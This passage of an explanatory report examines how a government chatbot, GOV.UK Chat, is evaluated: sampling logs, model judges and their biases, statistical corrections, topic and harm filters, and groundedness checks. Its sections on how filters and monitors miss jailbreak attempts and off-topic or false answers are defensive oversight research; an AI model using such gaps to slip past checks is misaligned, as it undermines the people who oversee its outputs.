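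Rare errors take the longest to find. If one answer in 5,000 contains a dangerous mistake of a particular kind, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 answers to find ten examples. At two minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. At that error rate, there would have been only about three such mistakes in the answers to the roughly 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat handled before its official launch.

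### Which answers to read

If some questions carry more risk than others, a team can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the log into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 10 per cent of questions concern benefits and tax, where a mistake could cost someone money, and 20 per cent of the answers to them are wrong. The other 90 per cent of questions are less risky, and 4 per cent of their answers are wrong.

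A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 100 high-risk ones, which gives a margin of about 8 points for that group. If the team reads 500 from each group instead, the margin for high-risk answers falls to 3.5 points. The team would find about 100 errors in the high-risk sample and 20 in the other, or 12 per cent of everything it read. But 12 per cent is not the error rate of the service, because the team deliberately read too many risky answers. To correct for this, it weights each group by its share of the traffic:

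(0.10 × 20%) + (0.90 × 4%) = 5.6%

A team cannot do this weighting if it reads only the answers that a monitor flagged or that users disliked. Suppose the application gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and a monitor flags 500 answers, of which 300 are wrong. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers will find an error rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate is 10 per cent. They will also miss the other 700 errors, which are likely to include most of the confident ones. A random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain about 37 errors, enough to show that the monitor misses more errors than it catches.

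A team can take a proper sample only if its records are complete and reliable. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audited chat services for people who owe money to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), found that the IRS had not assessed the services' accuracy or effectiveness. System reports showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three. For 2023 and 2024, they also showed more outcome codes (635,684) than live chats (613,056). An automated chatbot asked users whether its information had helped, but officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the responses.

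That chatbot used preprogrammed responses, not generative AI, so the audit can't be used to estimate the error rates of language models. It is relevant only as an example of a public body expanding a service without measuring it. Scripted chatbots are also much easier to check. The auditors followed 206 routes through the script and found responses that needed improvement on 29 of them. A language model application has no fixed set of routes, so its operator has to keep sampling its responses.

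A tool can also lose a safeguard when it moves from a pilot to full use. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. In the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that spot checks found higher error rates than in the pilot.

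The number of summaries checked matters more for estimating an error rate than the share checked. A random 0.3 per cent of 400,000 summaries would be 1,200, which is plenty. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against these tools, treats the low share as a failure of oversight. The change from the pilot review to sampling is more important, because the pilot review stopped faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers and a sample only estimates how many do.

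### Model judges

Expert marking is slow, so many teams use a language model as a judge for most of the marking. The judge receives the question, the application's answer and a marking scheme, often with an ideal answer or a source document. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), for example, prompts the judge to list the claims in the source needed to answer the question, then check whether each appears in the answer. The judge returns "incorrect" if a claim is wrong, "partial" if a necessary claim is missing and "complete" if all are present.

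GDS's judges score factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness. Precision usually means the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and recall usually means the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. If an ideal answer contains five facts, and the application makes four claims, three of which match, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. A low recall score would reveal an omission like the one Which? found in the answer on rent.

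Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a prompt for this with instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Researchers have found that judges can favour an answer because of its position, or because they wrote it themselves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error they all share. For instance, if the ideal answer leaves out an acceptable alternative, every judge that relies on it may mark that alternative wrong.

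#### Checking the judge against experts

To find out whether a judge is reliable, a team has experts mark some of the same answers and compares the results. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) did this for a judge that marked answers about legislation with the official answer in front of it. Per 1,000 answers, the results were:

| | Judge marked it wrong | Judge marked it right |
|---|---|---|
| Human marked it wrong | 271 | 9 |
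| Human marked it right | 108 | 612 |

The judge and the human agreed on 883 answers, or 88.3 per cent. The judge caught 271 of the 280 wrong answers (97 per cent) but also marked 108 of the 720 right answers as wrong (15 per cent), often because they were not specific enough. Overall, the judge marked 37.9 per cent of the answers as wrong, compared with 28 per cent for the human.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are right. If an application is 90 per cent accurate, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time and catch no errors at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

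kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a judge that passes everything scores 0. In the table above, chance agreement is (0.28 × 0.379) + (0.72 × 0.621), or about 0.55, and kappa is about 0.74.

How partly correct answers are counted can also change the result. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared several judges with human markers on 330 answers. When "incomplete" counted as agreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the markers 83.9 per cent of the time and a small Llama model 82.4 per cent. Under the stricter count, these rates fell to 68.7 and 50 per cent.

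Experts sometimes disagree too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 marks. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law, while another thought the reasoning implied it. Three model judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The models' closer agreement doesn't make them right, and it is hard to say which human mark they should have matched. An operator therefore has to decide how serious an omission is before using expert marks as ground truth.

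#### Facts the judge does not know

Judge models do best when they are given the correct answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o marked responses using a correct answer and an incorrect one for reference. On a sample of 235 responses, it agreed with one human rater 90 per cent of the time (kappa 0.81) and with another 86 per cent of the time (kappa 0.73).

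The results are worse when the judge must determine the facts itself. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy assistant for students, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 2, using the passages that the application had retrieved. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.40 on whether the passages supported the answer, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. Its correctness scores were also higher, averaging 1.44 against the humans' 1.24. A judge that sees only the retrieved passages may be unable to detect that the search missed a page containing an exception to the policy.

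*LegalScope* (2026) found a similar gap in Chinese law. On exam questions with reference answers, the correlation between the automatic scores and the reviewers' scores was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. On questions from real cases it fell to 0.31. The average automatic score was about the same in both settings (71.2 and 71.7), so nobody could have told from it that the marking had become less reliable. The real-case answers often contained typical confident errors, citing plausible rules in fluent prose but applying a rule too broadly, missing a condition or adding facts that nobody had supplied. The real-case comparison used only ten questions, though 28 groups of models answered each.

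Fluent answers may be harder to judge. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer on German legal problems. Measured against the expert who had written the reference, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers written by people, above the pass mark of 0.5, but 0 on answers written by language models. An operator that tests its judge on human writing could therefore greatly overestimate how well it judges the application's own answers.

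Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't always solve the problem, because the judge may rely on what it learned in training instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four sets of questions and told 13 judges to mark by the replacements. When the replacements for science questions were chosen at random, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, and it often rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what a judge had learned in training, so the judges were able to follow the instructions.

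Newer judges seem much less prone to this. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before answering lost far less accuracy than the version that doesn't. Many of the replacements were absurd, such as a politician in place of a goalkeeper, and plausible ones usually caused smaller drops. The weakness still matters for government guidance, where rates and thresholds change every year. A judge trained before a change might fail an answer that correctly gives the new figure or, if it has no reference answer, pass one that gives the old figure.

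### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as the team knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a judge catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of right ones. It marks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 70 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, for a total of 115, or 11.5 per cent. The flagged rate is always the sum of these two parts:

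flagged rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.115 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10, so 10 per cent of the answers are actually wrong. This method is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

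Without the correction, a judge can distort the measured improvement as well as the error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and fails 10 per cent of right ones. Such a judge would score a 76 per cent accurate service at about 76, but a 90 per cent accurate service at only 84. A 14-point improvement would therefore be measured as about 8 points.

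The team has to estimate the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate from answers that experts have marked, which adds uncertainty. If experts mark 100 wrong and 100 right answers to measure the first judge's two rates, the estimate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, even if the judge then marks an unlimited number of live answers. The margin would be smaller, about 4 points, if the experts instead marked 200 random live answers and the team did not use the judge.

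Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. By their formula, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct about 93 per cent of the time to beat the same amount of expert marking when the application is 90 per cent accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. This comparison concerns only the overall error rate, so a judge that fails it may still be useful for picking out answers for people to read.

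*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate approach each other, meaning that it flags right answers almost as often as wrong ones. If a judge flags 30 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, the formula divides by 0.10, so a 1-point error in the flagged rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

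The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on live answers as on the answers the experts marked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper states that its correction depends on those rates staying constant. For a public chatbot, there is a serious risk that the rates will differ. If the experts' set contains mostly obvious mistakes, the judge may catch 70 per cent of them but only 50 per cent of the errors in live answers, many of which are stated confidently. With a true error rate of 10 per cent, it would flag 9.5 per cent of live answers, and the formula would give an error rate of only 6.9 per cent. Measuring the judge separately for each topic or level of risk reduces this problem,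 but each group then needs its own expert-marked answers.

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method that combines a few expert marks with many automatic ones, and it also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. In its basic form, the calculation is:

estimate = experts' error rate on the small sample + (judge's flagged rate on all answers − judge's flagged rate on the small sample)

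Suppose experts mark 500 random answers and find that 10 per cent are wrong. The judge flags 12 per cent of the same 500, but only 11 per cent of all 20,000 answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more errors than the full set, so the estimate becomes 10 + (11 − 12) = 9 per cent. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a weight chosen to make the estimate more precise, so a poor judge has little influence.

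Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic method is biased if the experts' sample has a different true error rate from the answers the team wants to measure. The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this bias if the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of answers. A team with a complete log can also avoid it by drawing the experts' sample at random from the conversations in the month being measured.

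## Filters for off-topic and unwanted content

Reading a sample of the log shows how often an application was wrong, but only after users have received its answers. A filter acts before an answer reaches the user. It checks the user's message or the model's answer and blocks it, replaces it or lets it through. A topic filter checks whether the message or answer falls within the application's intended subject, so the result depends on the application. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, give the example of a user who asks a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code. The request is harmless, and a programming assistant should accept it, but it is off topic for the chatbot.

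A harm filter screens for content that almost any application should refuse, such as threats or hate speech. A format check tests text for a pattern, such as that of an email address, regardless of subject. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists off-topic content, toxicity, jailbreaks and personal data as separate risks that a developer might want filters for.

Developers can also instruct the model itself to refuse off-topic questions. This saves the expense of a separate filter but is unreliable. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 21 narrow roles and tested them with questions inside and outside each role. The models often failed to refuse outside questions that the testers had disguised.

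### Six ways to build a filter

The simplest filter compares text with a list of words or patterns. Umbraco, a web publishing system, offers such rules, for example to block mentions of a competitor's brand. GOV.UK Chat checks for personal data the same way. DSIT explains that the check treats a string of 16 digits as a payment card number, so it would presumably reject a 16-digit reference number too. Word lists are an imprecise way to judge topic, because "benefit" appears in questions about both Child Benefit and the benefits of yoga.

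A filter can also use embeddings, as GOV.UK Chat's search does, to measure how close a message is to the application's instructions or to stored examples. If the nearest examples are off topic, the filter blocks the message. But a question about renewing a French passport may score as very close to one about renewing a British passport.

A trained classifier is a small model trained on messages labelled on topic or off topic. A prompted model is a general language model that checks messages against a written description of what the application should accept. Staff can change what it accepts by editing the description.

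GOV.UK Chat's output filter is a prompted model. According to *Output guardrails*, GDS compared a single call covering all the rules with a separate call for each rule in July 2024. Separate calls would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. GDS chose the single call and accepted the risk that the model might fail on a complex prompt. It did some early work on a trained classifier but dropped it, so it has no full comparison of the classifier with the prompted model.

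A question router chooses among several responses instead of returning pass or fail. The Government Digital Service wants its router to help people ask clearer questions, keep harmful or irrelevant questions from reaching the answering stage, and suggest a next step when the tool can't help. A mistake can do less harm than in a plain filter, since someone whose question looks vague may get a clarifying question instead of a refusal. But if the router mistakes a factual question for a request for personal advice, the tool may never search for guidance.

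A probe reads the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a small probe that takes these numbers from three of the model's layers and, for each fragment of text, produces scores for harmful intent in the question, unsafe content in the answer and hallucination. An operator that uses a closed model through a cloud service, as GDS does, normally cannot access these numbers.

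| Construction | Speed and cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern rule | Almost instant and nearly free | Ignores context |
| Embedding similarity | Very fast, but someone must maintain the examples | Confuses similar meaning with the right scope |
| Trained classifier | About 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics card, plus the cost of training | Gets worse on new applications or after a change of scope |
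| Prompted model | Under 0.1 seconds with a well-tuned small model, longer with a large one | Follows gaps or ambiguities in its written policy |
| Question router | Similar to a prompted model | Sends a sound question to the wrong response |
| Probe | Less than 0.5 per cent extra delay per fragment, but needs access to the model | Picks up a weak or misleading signal |

Teams can also combine these methods. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid in which an embedding filter decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a prompted model. The hybrid was accurate, but the team at the ride-hailing company Uber chose a prompted model alone to avoid maintaining two systems.

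### Training a topic filter before there are any users

A new application has no real messages for a classifier to learn from, so Chua and colleagues used invented ones. They defined a message as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also listed awkward cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

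The researchers then had GPT-4o write system prompts for many imaginary applications, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. Random seed words and varied settings kept the examples from being too similar. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompt and message, about half of them off topic. They trained two small classifiers on part of this set.

Each classifier reads both the system prompt and the message, so it learns to judge whether a message fits a given set of instructions rather than a fixed list of forbidden subjects. A developer can therefore reuse it for another application by changing the system prompt. The cross-encoder version joins the two texts and processes them as a single sequence. The bi-encoder version processes them separately before combining the results, and can handle longer system prompts.

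Chua and colleagues tested these and several simpler methods on 17,201 invented pairs that they had kept out of training:

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic questions | 97% | 94% |
| Embedding similarity to six examples | 63% | 94% |
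| Embedding similarity to the system prompt | 42% | 97% |

The trained classifiers clearly beat the embedding methods, which missed many off-topic messages. Their lead over GPT-4o mini is smaller and may come partly from the test data, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages. The classifiers also did well on messages generated by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, but those were synthetic too. The researchers also paired random system prompts with requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. The cross-encoder caught only 68 per cent of the harmful ones.

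The agency has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no error rates from that use. The experiments were mostly in English, and messages were judged one at a time. This is a problem for follow-ups such as "What about my sister?", which have no clear topic without the earlier conversation. The method also needs an application with a definite purpose, because nothing is off topic if the system prompt allows people to chat about anything.

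### A production filter in 2026

Uber's system checks messages to its customer-facing assistants and checks the replies before customers receive them. The policy for each assistant is an allowlist, a written list of permitted requests and replies. A language model drafts the list from the assistant's code and product documents. The filter then runs in shadow mode, making decisions on live messages without enforcing them, and the team adds legitimate requests missing from the list.

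The alternative is a blocklist, which names what to refuse. Pal and colleagues compared several policies on a set of 2,180 mostly synthetic messages for four imaginary assistants, covering office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The hardest off-topic messages were sensible requests to the wrong assistant, such as a bank transfer requested from the travel assistant. The results below leave out messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests:

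| Policy given to the filter | Off-topic messages caught | Attacks caught | Sound messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| Blocklist | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after studying errors | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| Revised allowlist with a blocklist | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The blocklist did badly on off-topic messages because nobody can list every subject that an assistant should not discuss. Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist caught a few more messages but more than doubled the false alarms. The team had revised the allowlist after looking at errors on this same benchmark, which can inflate the score, so it also checked the gain on held-out examples.

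Filters are harder to judge on messages that combine a permitted request with an off-topic one. Someone might ask GOV.UK Chat about Child Benefit and also for baby name ideas. Uber's filter blocked 92.2 per cent of mixed messages. If an operator thinks the permitted half deserves an answer, those blocks count as false alarms, and the filter's false alarm rate rises from 3.6 to 17.1 per cent.

Uber's filter has to finish before the assistant can start, so Uber's target is for at least 90 per cent of filter calls to take less than a tenth of a second. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet this target consistently because each request had to travel to an outside server. Uber runs an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its parameters for each fragment of text. The model returns a single fragment, allow or block. About 93 per cent of the input is instructions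 shared between calls, and the server reuses its earlier processing of them.

In load tests, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. At 30 or more requests per second, the slowest 1 per cent took more than 100 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. In an earlier comparison, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was only slightly faster than the chosen model (81 milliseconds against 95) and approved only 49 to 67 per cent of legitimate messages, while the chosen model approved at least 99 per cent.

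Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent of legitimate messages and allows less than 2 per cent of those it should block. A stronger model labels live examples without seeing the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The paper doesn't state how many examples the two rates are based on. The rate of wrong blocks probably excludes the 2.1 per cent of prompts that the system rejects for being too long.

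### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A filter with a false alarm rate of only 3 per cent can still block more on-topic messages than off-topic ones, because in most applications nearly all messages are on topic. Suppose 2 per cent of 100,000 messages are off topic, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of these and 3 per cent of the rest. It blocks 1,900 of the 2,000 off-topic messages and 2,940 of the 98,000 on-topic ones, so only 39 per cent of its 4,840 blocks are correct.

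The base rate is the share of messages that are off topic. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the same filter would make 19,000 correct blocks and 2,400 false alarms, so 89 per cent of its blocks would be right. Tests with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages therefore make filters look much better than they will be in use. In the Singapore study, 95 per cent of GPT-4o mini's blocks were right, which implies that it flagged about 5 per cent of the on-topic messages. At a base rate of 2 per cent, only about 28 per cent would be right.

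*SingProbe Technical Report* shows a similar drop for a harm filter, measured by F1, which is high only if a filter catches most unsafe answers and most of its flags are right. SingProbe averaged 0.87 on eight prepared test sets but 0.65 on answers that a model wrote freely, even though it classified 96 per cent of those answers correctly. The report attributes the low F1 scores on the freely written answers largely to the rarity of unsafe ones. Three other detectors labelled these answers by majority vote, so some of SingProbe's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

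Many filters give each message a score and block those above a threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. For the same 100,000 messages, a filter might perform like this:

| Threshold | Off-topic messages caught | Off-topic messages missed | Sound messages blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,960 | 40 | 7,840 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,940 | 39% |
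| 0.8 | 1,600 | 400 | 490 | 77% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets through another 300 off-topic messages but avoids wrongly blocking 2,450 on-topic ones. The change is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems unlikely on a government service, where a missed off-topic message might waste a little computing time but a false alarm could leave someone without an answer about their benefits. A filter for dangerous content could reasonably use a lower threshold. Chua and colleagues found that operators typically chose thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

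### Why a block rate does not measure accuracy

Operators can easily count how many messages a filter blocks, but the count combines correct blocks with false alarms. The filter in the example blocks 4.84 per cent of messages. A much worse filter that caught only 1,000 of the off-topic messages and wrongly blocked 3,840 on-topic ones would have the same block rate. A sudden rise in the rate could mean that users have started asking different questions or that the filter has become stricter. Pal and colleagues use block rates to find messages worth investigating and warn that the rates are not estimates of error rates.

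To measure a filter's accuracy, someone has to label random samples of both the messages it blocked and the messages it let through. Labelling the blocked ones is fairly quick, but misses take far longer to find because only 100 of the 95,160 messages that passed in the example were off topic, or about one in 950. Teams therefore also test filters on prepared messages with known labels, which measures the catch rate on those messages but not on new messages from the public.

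Sometimes the messages are not available to label. GOV.UK Chat saves a question only after it has passed the check for personal data, so staff can't use the database to count the harmless questions the check rejected. Privacy rules and contracts can also stop staff from reading live messages at all. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) looked for a way to check filters under such restrictions.

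In a test on 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless messages, three open filters on average missed between 46 and 59 per cent of the messages they should have flagged and wrongly flagged between 6 and 10 per cent of the others. The datasets contain many deliberate attacks, so the miss rates may differ on ordinary traffic.

The researchers then built "correctness models", which predict from a message and a filter's decision whether the decision was right. They tested each model on a dataset it had not seen, to imitate the move from testing to live use. Always predicting that the weakest filter was right would have been accurate 58 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, was accurate 84 per cent of the time for that filter. The gains were smaller for the two better filters.

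This method helps an operator choose which decisions to check again, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate. Some of the other correctness models produced probabilities, and even the best calibrated of these was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for ranking decisions, not for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

### GOV.UK Chat's filter results

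In the two pilots, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to provoke an inappropriate or harmful answer and reports that its filters stopped all of them. If each attempt was one question, the attempts made up about 1.9 per cent of the 26,508 questions asked.

The value of this result depends on how GDS found the attempts, which it does not explain. If GDS counted only attempts that the filters flagged, the 508 would exclude any that the filters missed. GDS staff also reviewed samples of conversations by hand, which could have revealed some missed attempts but probably not rare ones. Even if GDS had identified all 508 independently of the filters, no successes in 508 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent for similar attempts.

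GDS has not claimed that the filters block everything. Before the first pilot, DSIT acknowledged that users might still produce improper output. Later assessments, including one with the AI Security Institute, found the tool resilient overall but did not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

The pilot results don't show how many ordinary questions the filters blocked by mistake. GOV.UK Chat answered 88 per cent of questions within its scope, so the filters wrongly blocked at most about 12 per cent of them. The true share is probably much lower, because a question can also go unanswered when the search finds no suitable guidance or the wording is too ambiguous. GDS would need to break down the unanswered questions by cause to show how many the filters blocked.

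The filters also make people wait longer, because users can't see any of an answer until the output filter has passed all of it. GDS is considering streaming, which would show the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of its filters.

When an application streams its answer, users may read unwanted text before a filter catches it. In Umbraco's system, for example, word and pattern rules run during streaming, but filters that use a model run only after the answer is complete. An operator could hold back and check a sentence or two at a time, but this would lose some of the speed of streaming and repeat some of the work. A probe avoids the repetition because it scores each fragment as the model writes it. In tests of how well filters located unsafe text within an answer, SingProbe had an average AUROC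 of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best filter that used a separate model.

Probes may also give some warning before an answer becomes unsafe. SingProbe's developers took 500 partial answers that were still harmless, recorded the probe's score for each and generated eight continuations of each. About 2 per cent of the continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43 per cent in the group with the highest.

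A check on part of an answer can't account for later words that can change its meaning. GOV.UK Chat's reply about repaying the winter fuel payment began with an unqualified "No" and mentioned the income threshold only later. A streaming filter would have had to release or block the opening before the condition appeared.

### On topic and false

A filter that checks only the topic of an answer cannot catch a false answer that is on topic. Suppose GOV.UK Chat tells one person that the deadline for an online tax return is 31 January, which is correct, and tells another that it is 31 March. Both answers are about tax return deadlines, so a filter that passes the first must also pass the second. The Singapore classifier does not even process the answer, only the system prompt and the user's message.

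Harm filters have the same weakness, since the wording of a wrong deadline is neither abusive nor dangerous. None of the example rules in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* concerns factual accuracy, and GDS relies partly on users to check it. Its guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, warns that AI tools can confidently give false information and advises people to double-check the answers.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested filters against real failures. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations with enough evidence of what the chatbot had written. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of the incidents. Model flaws caused 76 per cent of the incidents and deliberate abuse only 15 per cent, so a defence aimed mainly at attackers would address a minority of them.

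The researchers then replayed the conversations through ten moderation systems, along with corrected versions to check for false alarms. They concluded that the systems left a significant gap in protection. This only partly supports the argument, because most such systems look for harmful content, not off-topic content. The incidents also came from public reports, which are more likely to cover embarrassing or newsworthy failures than errors that attract little notice, such as a wrong date.

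A filter can catch some false statements if it has information to check them against. For example, Uber's output policy forbids replies that claim abilities the assistant doesn't have. The filter can catch these replies because the policy describes what the assistant can do. A groundedness check gives a filter source documents to compare with the answer.

SingProbe is designed to detect falsehoods without any sources. Its developers trained it on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated and on answers labelled as safe or unsafe, so the two tasks can be compared using the same internal numbers. In one experiment, its AUROC was 0.97 for unsafe answers but only 0.80 for hallucinations. On answers that the model wrote freely, its average AUROC for hallucinations fell to 0.73, meaning that when it compared a correct answer with a hallucinated one, it ranked them in the wrong order more than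 a quarter of the time. Results on seven sets of questions ranged from 0.86 to 0.49, and the lowest is no better than guessing.

Defenders of topic filters can argue that a narrow scope prevents many errors, even if the filter can't recognise them. Pal and colleagues note that an assistant may hallucinate when it handles requests outside its purpose. GDS similarly prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one when guidance is limited or the question is out of scope.

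A filter can reduce errors by removing questions on subjects the application handles poorly. Suppose an application gets 100 questions. Eighty are on subjects it handles well, and it gets 5 per cent of them wrong, or four. The other 20 are on subjects where it gets 30 per cent wrong, or six. A filter that removes the second group cuts the errors from ten to four and the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but it also removes 14 correct answers.

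The four errors that remain are on topic, so the filter will let them through. The operator also needs accuracy figures for each subject to decide which ones to exclude, and GDS has published none. A narrower scope wouldn't help much when the errors concern a service's main subjects. GOV.UK Chat gave a wrong answer to an ordinary tax question, about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, and a topic filter could have stopped it only by refusing all questions of that kind.

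## Checking answers against their sources

Unlike a topic filter, a groundedness check compares each claim in an answer with the documents that the application retrieved, and flags the claims that those documents don't support. Researchers also call groundedness "faithfulness".

Models still add claims that are not in the source when they are given it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how faithfully models summarise documents. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6 per cent.

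### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose someone asks GOV.UK Chat what it costs to register a company online. The fee has been £100 since February 2026, according to the official guidance quoted in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026). The wrong fees in the table are made up.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "It costs £100." The retrieved page gives this fee. | "It costs £50." The retrieved page gives this fee, but nobody has updated it. |
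| **Unsupported** | "It costs £100." The retrieved page gives only the fee for postal applications. | "It costs £30." No retrieved page gives this fee. |

A groundedness check should pass both answers in the top row and flag both in the bottom row. If the operator is looking for false answers, the check would miss the £50 answer in the top row and raise a false alarm on the unsupported £100 answer. GDS would probably still want to flag that answer, because GOV.UK Chat is meant to use only the guidance, and a user who opened the linked page wouldn't find the fee there.

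*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) has models describe neighbourhoods from a factual brief, and it also marks whether information comes from the brief separately from whether it is correct. In its example, the model correctly names a neighbourhood that the brief doesn't name, and gives a number of stations that has no basis in the brief.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that if the sources are accurate, a check for unfaithful claims also covers factual errors. Groundedness is therefore a reasonable substitute for ground truth when the source is a well-maintained website. But the check covers only what an answer states, so an answer can pass on every claim and still leave out an important rule.

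### How the check works

Most checks follow four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each small enough to be right or wrong by itself. "The area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit" contains three.
2. Match each claim to the retrieved passages that bear on it.
3. Decide whether the passage entails the claim (the claim must be true if the passage is), contradicts it or is silent on it.
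4. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision for the whole answer.

Each step can introduce errors. Splitting can separate a rule from its condition, so that "you can claim if you live in England" becomes "you can claim". Matching can fail when the support is spread over several passages. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that retrieves documents, uses a judge that compares each claim with one passage at a time, so a correct claim that needs two passages together gets no credit. The same project at first logged only some of the retrieved passages. Three runs with the incomplete log showed no difference in faithfulness between two versions of the application, and the difference appeared only when the team repeated the test with a complete log.

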